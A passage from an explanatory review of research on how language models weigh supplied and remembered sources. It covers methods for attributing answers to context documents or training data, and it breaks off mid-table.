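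The models were also less likely to accept a false sentence about a well-known subject. In these two-step conversations, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence for 84.6 percent of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 53.8 percent of the most-viewed ones. This fits the earlier finding that models recall common facts more reliably. For all five models, the odds of accepting the sentence fell by 31 to 40 percent with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's page views.

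The wording of the task mattered even more. The models almost always followed the document when told to use only that, but did so in 6 to 71 percent of cases when told to use their own knowledge. Instructing a search chatbot to base its answers on the results could therefore make it repeat a false claim it would otherwise have corrected. Jeripity Venkata also suggests that older studies disagreed because the quality of the writing differed. In one, researchers swapped names in existing passages, which left inconsistencies, and models kept their original answers about 47 percent of the time. In another, models followed fluent passages written for the study about 96 percent of the time.

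A model can also weigh a claim differently depending on whether it comes from the user or a document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attributed the same kinds of claim to a user or a document and tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. On average, models that had been wrong accepted a correct claim 78 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the source and the questions, but models that had been right kept their answer against a false claim only 31 to 41 percent of the time.

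The format of a document can also affect its influence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how models use passages of text and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in short three-part statements. On questions that either source could answer, GPT-5.1 scored 90.2 out of 100 when the two agreed, 68.5 when the text was wrong and 46.7 when the database entry was wrong. Models that answered directly tended to follow the database entries even when these were false, but asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift them towards the text. A wrong figure in a table about coffee might therefore have more influence than a correct explanation in the paragraph below it.

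### Where source preferences come from

Schuster and colleagues assume that models learn source preferences from training data that reflects how people judge credibility. This is plausible because their sources were fictional, so the models must have generalised from words such as "registry" and "herald". In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random strings, a model also learned more from text that carried a marker of past reliability. But Schuster and colleagues did not test their assumption. All of their models had also been through post-training, which could have created or changed the preferences.

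Khan and colleagues do not determine what causes the models' preferences. They suggest that models may agree with each other because they learned from much of the same web text, but they also found very different preferences in two models built on the same pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which points to post-training. They then counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training collections. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and ranked high. These counts don't rule out that the preferences come from the training data, because an article that criticises an outlet's standards counts the same as one that praises them.

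Song and colleagues provide the best causal evidence. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with a made-up shop name. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop over another with an equally suitable product 70 to 75 percent of the time. When the figure in training was 20 percent, they chose it 25 to 29 percent of the time. The same models began with a mild preference for Amazon over three competitors, choosing it in 54 to 63 percent of cases, and balanced training brought this close to 50 percent.

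A developer could therefore create a source preference in post-training without telling the model which sources to trust. The result doesn't show that the preference for Walmart or government registries arose this way. Running the same source tests on the base version of an open model such as OLMo 2 would help show whether the preference existed before post-training.

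## Can the influence of each supplied source be measured?

The experiments on source preferences averaged over thousands of questions, so they show which kinds of source a model tends to follow, but not which document led to a particular sentence in a particular answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for attempts to identify that document by scoring each source in the context for its importance to the answer. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word.

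Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure whether a source influenced an answer, not whether it supports the answer. If a paper warns against drinking more than six cups of coffee a day and a chatbot misreads this as two, a good attribution method would point to the misread sentence, even though that sentence doesn't support the chatbot's claim.

### Removing one source at a time

The most direct method is the leave-one-out test described earlier. As a formula:

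score of source i = log P(answer | all sources) − log P(answer | all sources except i)

The researcher keeps the original answer fixed and measures the probability of its tokens under each version of the context, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. To test one sentence of the answer, the researcher uses only the probability of that sentence, given the question, the context and the answer up to that point. With n sources, the test takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with the full context and one with each source removed. Researchers can also compare the results with a model's own account of which sources it used.

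One weakness is that the score depends on exact wording. If removing the source changes only the wording of a finding, and not the claim or its emphasis, this still counts as a loss in the score.

The computation required also grows with the length of the context. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) reduced it in several ways for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They reuse the model's calculations for the text before the removed source, which is the same as in the full context. This saves about half the work without changing the scores. They also test whole paragraphs before sentences. In a context of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, the ordinary method needs 101 runs. Testing the paragraphs, keeping the two with the highest scores and then testing their 20 sentences takes 32 runs, most of them on a much shorter text. A small model from the same family can also estimate the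 scores for a large one. Combining these methods made the test over 300 times faster in some cases.

The paragraph method assumes that the effect of removing a whole paragraph is about equal to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two. But the assumption fails badly when sources repeat each other.

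### When sources repeat each other

In an invented example, a chatbot has three sources about coffee. A and B are near-copies of the same article, and C is a separate study. The table shows the probability that the chatbot makes a particular claim in its answer, given each combination of sources.

| Sources in the context | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 |
| A or B | 0.80 |
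| A and B | 0.85 |
| C and either A or B | 0.88 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

Removing A lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because B still provides the same information. A and B therefore score 0.02 each. Removing C lowers the probability to 0.85, so C scores 0.05. (Log-probabilities would give the same order.) By this measure C is the most influential source, even though removing A and B together would lower the probability to 0.30.

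The effects are also hard to measure from outside because they are small. Someone who couldn't see token probabilities would have to generate many answers and count how often the claim appeared. To tell a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.90, they would need roughly 2,000 answers from each version of the context.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle the copies differently. A source's Shapley value is how much it raises the probability when the sources are added to an empty context one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

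| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| B, A, C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| C, A, B | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.31** | **0.31** | **0.08** |

Whichever copy is added first gets most of the credit, and each copy is added before the other in half of the orders. The three values add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

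The rankings differ because the methods measure different things. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one source and keeping the rest. This is the right measure for a publisher who wants to know whether withdrawing an article would have affected the answer. A Shapley value divides the credit for the whole rise among the sources, which makes more sense for deciding how to share a payment between publishers. However, A's Shapley value would be 0.59 without B in the context, so a website that copies the article can take nearly half of the original's credit while adding almost nothing.

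Exact Shapley values need the probability for every combination of sources, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n sources, or 8 runs for three sources and 1,024 for ten. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For every token in the context, the method stores a vector that represents the text before it. To explain a word in the answer, it finds the positions where the preceding text is most similar and takes a vote among the tokens stored there. Exact Shapley values for this vote can be calculated without rerunning the language model. They can trace a single number or name, but they measure contributions to the vote, which may differ from contributions to the model's own prediction.

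### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed, needs fewer runs because it removes many sources at once. It has three steps:

1. Choose random sets of sources to remove, giving every source an even chance of staying.
2. Run the model on each reduced context, record the probability p of the original answer, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), called the logit.
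3. Fit a formula that predicts the logit by adding up one weight for each source that is present. The weights are the attribution scores.

The logit is easier to predict with a sum because it can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

Fitting such a formula to all eight combinations of A, B and C gives weights of about 1.54 for each copy and 0.55 for C. These weights rank the sources in the same order as the Shapley values, since both methods average over many combinations. But a simple sum can't represent that each copy adds little when the other is present. The fitted formula predicts that removing A from the full context would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.79, when it actually falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

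Sums work much better when sources contribute separate information. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. ContextCite found them with only 32 runs. Normally, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but its fitting procedure, LASSO, favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

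*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that ContextCite has to do new runs and fit a new formula for every answer. It proposes learning to attribute from the model's attention weights instead.

### Gradients and attention

A language model's attention weights record how much it draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a simple score that adds up the attention weights from the answer to each source across the whole model. The model already computes these weights in an ordinary run, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Attention shows where the model takes information from, but it doesn't show whether that information changes the answer.

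Another method uses gradients, which measure how much the answer's log-probability would respond to a tiny change in each input token. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for every source. But removing a document is a large change, and its effect may be very different from what a tiny change suggests.

| Method | Runs for n sources | Runs for 98 sources |
|---|---|---|
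| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 99 |
| ContextCite | As many as the researcher chooses | 32 in the Antarctica example |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | About 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Gradients | One forwards, one backwards | The same |
| Attention | One | The same |

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, start from gradients and add corrections. They treat removal as gradual, so that a source can have any strength from full to zero. The effect of removing source i is then a sum:

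effect of removing i = linear term + quadratic term + cubic term + …

The gradient gives the linear term for all sources at once. The later terms capture how the effect changes as the source gets weaker, but computing them directly would take far too long, because the cubic coefficients for 1,000 tokens would fill a table with a billion entries. Instead, the algorithm changes all the sources together in random proportions, measures the response, and averages the results to get estimates for each source.

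Unlike the faster methods above, this one comes with a guarantee. It depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the coefficients of the later terms to shrink very quickly. If the assumption holds, then with a probability of 99 percent every estimate is within a chosen error ε (up to a constant factor), and the number of runs grows in proportion to:

√log(1/ε) / ε

The number of sources doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer context needs no more runs, although each run takes longer. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can use substantially fewer runs in the worst case. Each of these runs computes derivatives as well as probabilities, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run.

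The guarantee depends on the stability assumption, for which there is little evidence. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one question and 12 short texts, one of which contained the answer. They identified that text from its gradient, measured its effect exactly, and used the algorithm only for the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the first four terms, as stability requires. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that testing all 12 texts directly might have been faster. Even a perfect estimate would have the same weakness as leave-one-out tests, since A and B would still score 0.02 each.

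### How to test the scores

No one knows in advance how much each source influenced a real answer, so researchers test a method's influence scores by checking how well they predict the effect of removing sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures, one of which is the top-k log-probability drop. They remove the k highest-scoring sources together and record how far the answer's log-probability falls. A larger drop means the method found sources with more influence on the answer.

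The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of scores. The researcher removes random groups of sources and, for each group, uses the total score of the remaining sources as a prediction. The researcher then ranks the groups by prediction and by the answer's actual probability, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly.

For the three coffee sources, using all eight combinations, the results are:

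| Measure | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability drop, top source | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability drop, top two sources | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Linear datamodeling score | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Leave-one-out necessarily scores best on the top source because it measures the effect of removing each source alone. It does much worse on the top two, since it selects C and one copy and leaves the other copy in place. Its linear datamodeling score is still 0.85, so a fairly high score doesn't mean the method has ranked the sources sensibly.

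Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. On questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 with Llama, compared with 0.88 for AttriBoT and 0.39 for TokenShapley. On HotpotQA, TokenShapley scored only 0.11 or 0.12 with each model, which suggests that its vote is a poor substitute for the language model there. But Trinh and colleagues point out that the measures favour methods built in the same way. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals, and the linear datamodeling score is also calculated from random removals.

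### When the model already knows the answer

In the first coffee example, removing the large cohort study hardly changed the answer because the model could produce the same finding from training. Trinh and colleagues wanted to know how attribution methods behave in such cases.

To test this, the researchers needed to control what a model knew, so they trained a copy of each model on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context contained three passages from that collection and three from a collection the copy had not seen, which GPT-4o joined into one continuous document.

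They first compared how each method ranked the passages in the original model and in the copy, using a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on average, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. After the extra training, the scores from the three methods that use the answer's log-probability generally fell, while TokenShapley's scores, which come from vectors inside the model, changed only slightly.

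Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a fault because they think a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model has learned the same thing elsewhere. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, and expect a method to assign a statement to no source if the model produced it from training. The disagreement is partly about what "contribute" means. If it means causal influence, the scores are right to fall when the model no longer needs the passage, but if it means support, a removal test is unsuitable. The extra training could also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the passages, which might explain some of the shifts.

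The second test is harder to dismiss. Trinh and colleagues selected questions that the copy could answer without any context but the original model could not, so the extra training must have supplied the answer. They then used each method's scores to guess which passages came from the training collection, assuming that removing a relevant passage has little effect if the model already knows its content. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

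So a low score isn't good evidence that a claim came from training. The source may be irrelevant, the model may have already learned the information in training, or another source may contain the same information, and the score alone doesn't show which. Overlap between sources seems to have been common in this experiment. For Qwen3 32B, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest improved the model's accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three lost only 44 percent of the improvement, because the remaining passages could supply much of the same information.

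Running the model with no context would settle some of these cases. In the invented example, the claim had a probability of 0.20 without any source, so the model couldn't reliably have produced it from training. If that probability had been 0.85, no source could have had much influence, however well it supported the claim.

### How a model decides to add a citation

Removal tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal activity can also look for the parts that produce a given behavior, as van Dort and Heuss did for citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

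The model processes text in layers, each of which updates the vector for every token. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another component, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. To find out which heads and MLPs affect the decision to cite, van Dort and Heuss asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated document. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

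They then copied individual vectors from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After the model had written the answer, they measured the gap in log-probability between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The score for each patch is:

score = (gap after patching − gap with unrelated document) / (gap with relevant document − gap with unrelated document)

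If the gap is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one, a patch that raises the gap from −2 to 0.5 scores 0.5 because it restores half of the difference.

They found no single part that controls citation. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the effect, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent. This suggests that several conditions have to hold before the model cites anything. One of them seems to be quite shallow. The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, yet changing the model's vector for that word was enough to restore or break the citation, apparently because the vector records whether the document also mentioned Uganda. If the model cited a document because the answer came from it, one would expect the vector for the answer itself to be among the most important, but it was not.

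van Dort and Heuss tested these parts by strengthening or weakening them. Multiplying the output of the parts that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of the parts that citation depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. However, when they strengthened a combined set of parts across the whole set of questions, correct citations became more common and so did unwarranted ones. The parts therefore seem to affect how readily the model cites, with less effect on whether it cites the right thing.

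The intervention transferred only weakly to HotpotQA, where a correct citation had to name every necessary document and no others. The share of correct citations rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

A preference for matching names would help explain why a few copied words could draw a citation to the wrong document in the earlier experiments. But the unrelated documents in this study were about other subjects, so they lacked both the name in the question and the answer. Testing a document about Uganda that never mentions its capital would show more clearly whether the model responds to the name or the answer. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so their results don't show how far answering and citing rely on the same parts of the model. All of these results come from one small model.

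### Steering between context and memory

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model determines whether its answer follows a document or the knowledge stored in its parameters. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", first without any added text and then after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, even when reworded, and incorrectly with it.

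They then averaged the model's vectors at the end of the prompt for each version and found the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. This was layer 10 in Llama, 16 in Gemma and Mistral, and 21 in Qwen. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction v, which they added to the model's vector h while it processed new questions:

new h = h + αv, where v = average without the false statement − average with it

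A positive α should push the model towards its memory, and a negative α towards the context. The table shows the results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. The remaining answers contained both candidates or neither.

| Model | Gave only the remembered answer, before and after steering towards memory | Gave only the context's answer, before and after steering towards context |
|---|---|---|
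| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Directions from random splits of the data had almost no effect, so the change doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The direction Lou and colleagues found on NQ-Swap also worked on other question sets without adjustment, although the gains ranged from large to negligible.

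It is less clear that the direction represents a choice between conflicting sources, because the two prompts also differ in whether they contain a passage at all. Lou and colleagues therefore computed similar directions from passages that agreed with the model or had nothing to do with the question. On one test set, their original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9 to 86.5 percent, and the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0 percent, so most of the effect can't depend on conflict. The gap between the two directions was clearer when they steered towards the context. On another test set, the original direction raised the share of answers from the context from 27.4 to 44.5 percent, while the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 34.0 percent.

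Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict. Across four test sets, the models answered every selected question correctly without steering. Steering towards memory lowered their accuracy to between 81 and 98 percent, and steering towards context lowered it to between 86 and 92 percent.

More reliance on context isn't always an improvement. On RGB, where the retrieved documents are deliberately false and the model earns points for repeating their false answer, steering raised Llama's score from 62 to 82. On CRAG, where the documents are ordinary web pages of mixed quality and the model earns points for true answers, the score rose only from 23.7 to 25.8.

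The direction changes a model's reliance on its context as a whole, so it can't separate the influence of A, B and C. The experiments show that researchers can steer a model along the direction, but they don't show that researchers can use it to measure how much a given answer relied on the context. Some answers also stay the same under steering. After reading that the George V Coast is part of Africa, a model kept giving that answer however strongly the researchers steered it towards what it had learned in training, that the coast is in Antarctica.

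## Can an answer be traced to the training documents behind it?

When a model answers from what it learned in training, as one did about the George V Coast, removing sources from the context can't show where the answer came from. A researcher has to look in the training data, either for text that resembles the answer or for documents that changed the answer's probability. A search can find similar text within seconds. Measuring a document's effect on the probability would require training the model again without that document. This costs far too much for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

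### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), highlights phrases in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including the post-training examples. Ai2 has since connected the tool to its Olmo 3 models, according to Willison.

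Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 builds a sorted index in advance. The index has an entry for every position in the training data, ordered like a dictionary by the text that follows that position. Suppose an answer contains "coffee drinkers had a lower risk of stroke". The software looks up where this text would go in the index, and finds that it falls between an entry beginning "coffee drinkers had a lower rate" and one beginning "coffee drinkers had a lower risk than". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, so a single lookup shows that it is "coffee drinkers had a lower risk".

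OLMoTrace then processes the answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest match that starts at each token, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products. The number it keeps is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer.
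3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The query is the user's question together with the whole answer, and brighter colours mark the more relevant documents.

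Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computation, on 98 conversations. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the results from 0 to 3, and the average score was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

OLMoTrace can help users check facts. When an OLMo answer included the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. Users can often follow a link to the original webpage to judge its reliability.

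It is less suited to studying emphasis, because the second step favours unusual phrases. Five tokens that each make up 1 percent of the training data have a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while two tokens that each make up one in ten million have a product of 10⁻¹⁴. The tool would therefore keep a two-word technical term before a five-word stock phrase, even if the stock phrase better reflects how people usually write about coffee. If a common phrase is kept, the user sees ten documents whether the training data contains eleven copies or eleven million. The highlights can also mislead, because, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out, merging overlapping matches can create a highlighted passage that never occurs in full in the training data.

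OLMoTrace also needs the complete training data, since a missing match means little if the index covers only part of it. Outsiders couldn't build such an index for ChatGPT, because OpenAI describes its training data only in broad categories. Researchers can use a model's internal vectors to estimate how often a name appeared in the training data, but that estimate can't identify a document.

### Why a match doesn't prove influence

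Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. A model can combine patterns from thousands of articles to produce a sentence about coffee that may happen to appear word for word on one obscure page. The model might have written the same sentence even if the developer had left that page out of the training data.

A document can also influence an answer without sharing any long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the known source of code whose variables and functions had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name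 breaks a long match into short pieces that also occur in many other documents. Paraphrasing would presumably cause the same problem.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements that OLMo 2 32B had made in several languages. The tool found little matching text in any language, and most of it was in the reasoning around the verdict. The matches therefore reveal very little about why the model reached one verdict rather than another.

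Better search tools can distinguish documents that support an answer from those that merely resemble it. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles, then added decoys that kept an article's topic but removed the fact needed for the answer. For questions disguised by tricks such as role-play, the share of correct documents that its trained scoring model ranked in the top ten was 13.2 percentage points higher than the best existing method's. But a document that supports an answer may not have influenced it, just as a correct citation may point to a source the chatbot didn't use.

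### The influence function

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if a document had been missing from training, without training the model again. Ideally, training ends where the average penalty is lowest. At that point, the pulls of all the documents on the model's parameters cancel out. Removing one document leaves a small imbalance, and the parameters have to shift until the remaining pulls cancel again. For a collection of n documents, the effect on the answer is roughly:

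fall in the answer's log-probability ≈ (1/n) × g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

The gradient g_document lists how much the penalty on the document would change with a tiny change in each parameter, and g_answer is the same list for the answer. H is the curvature, which measures how sharply the average penalty rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts g_document into a shift in the parameters. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies each entry in g_answer by the matching entry in this shift and adds up the results.

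A model with two parameters shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). Comparing the gradients directly gives A a score of 2 × 2 = 4 and B a score of 1 × 1 = 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, dividing by it changes the scores to 4 / 4 = 1 for A and 1 / 0.5 = 2 for B. Removing A hardly changes the first parameter because the other documents constrain it tightly, while removing B has more effect because they leave the second parameter fairly free.

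### Making the formula affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, H would be a table with 10¹⁸ entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to avoid computing H. Gradient similarity ignores the curvature and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million.

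The number of documents is a further obstacle, because every document needs its own gradient. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can run several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. However, each run in its speed test scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens, and the training data of OLMo 2 is nearly 18 million times larger. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to predict the results of gradient comparisons from the text alone. Their method was 18 to 35 times faster than a leading gradient method, but it leaves out the curvature and performs much worse on kinds of text it didn't see in training.

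The formula also relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. Developers tend to stop training before the penalty reaches its minimum, and the curvature can be negative in some directions. Researchers can adjust H to make the calculation work, but then the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the document. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that the adjusted result approximates the proximal Bregman response, which is roughly the effect of changing a document's weight while keeping the model close to its trained state.

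### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods start from the step at which the model was trained on a document and estimate how the resulting change to the parameters carried through every later step. They don't assume that training reached a minimum, but small errors can build up. Suppose each later step preserves 99.9 percent of the change but the method assumes 99.85 percent. After 1,000 steps, 37 percent of the change remains and the method estimates 22 percent. After 10,000 steps, the estimate is about 150 times too small.

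Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured such errors by leaving one example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run exactly. They found that existing methods assumed SGD, a simple training algorithm, although developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which is more complicated. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings of examples. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

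| Model | Learning rate | Method that assumes SGD | Method that allows for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting the algorithm helped in every case, but the estimates remained poor for Llama at the higher learning rate. In tests on small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that the errors also grew with the number of training steps after an example. Pretraining a large model takes many steps, so the influence of a document used early in training is probably the hardest to estimate.

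### Tests with known sources

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find documents that were known to have taught a model something. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. For a fact with N documents, a method's score was the share of those documents it ranked in its top N.

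A method called TRAK scored about 0.9 with one document per fact, but below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues also added distractors that had the same format as the test questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's score fell to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, but its task was easy because the invented function names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

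Part of the problem is that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual methods average over all of them. These tokens can also have very small gradients. If the model gives a token a probability of p, its gradient under the normal training penalty is:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

The factor 1 − p is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the words that state it contribute to the document's score. Words that state common claims about coffee therefore probably contribute little, since a model has probably learned those claims very well.

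Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and as many distractors, comparing gradients directly had scored 0.01, the same as random guessing among 5,000 documents. Either change alone raised the score to about a third, and both together raised it to 1.00. The improvement is impressive, but the test used short invented facts that the model had learned in a brief extra round of training.

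Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test closer to real pretraining. They trained a model from scratch on Wikipedia and asked it 3,221 questions about facts that the data reasonably supported, such as the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both names in each fact the model had learned, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, but models can also guess facts from related ones.

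The first model had learned 261 facts that the second had not. For each, the researchers checked whether the influence methods could find the sentences they had removed. Even with the best method, at most 26 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names in the fact. K-FAC mostly returned sentences that mentioned just one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France might still help a model learn that Paris is the capital of France, so these results aren't all mistakes. But a reader who expected a list of documents stating the fact would find that most of them don't.

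The methods worked better for some grammatical patterns than for others. Up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences were relevant for the pattern in "There are few cars", but only 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself".

### Changing the data

If influence scores are right, changing the highest-scoring examples should change the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They scored post-training examples by their estimated influence on how often a model declined to answer an unanswerable question. They then retrained the models after deleting the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5 percent of examples, or doubling that group's weight.

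Removing the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The models declined more often when the researchers replaced the original responses with polite refusals, and less often when they replaced them with attempts to answer. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect. The scores had therefore identified examples that could affect the behaviour, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of removing them. A high influence score for a coffee article doesn't establish that removing the article would change the answer.

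Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe a similar result on toxic language from Coalson and colleagues. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then suppressed the most harmful 2 percent of tokens during training, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. As in the tests on invented facts, most of the effect came from a few tokens that whole-document scores had obscured.

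Researchers who trace the same answer with different kinds of methods could also get quite different lists of documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Some methods used gradients, and others used a model's internal states, text similarity or shared words. Agreement was moderate between methods that used the same kind of information and low between methods that used different kinds.

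### Why common claims are the hardest to trace

Even with a perfect method, it would be hard to trace a widely repeated claim to particular documents. Suppose the probability a model gives each claim about coffee exactly matches the share of 1,000 comparable passages that state it. The table shows how much a claim's log-probability would fall if the developer removed one passage that states it.

| Passages that state the claim | Probability of the claim | Fall after removing one |
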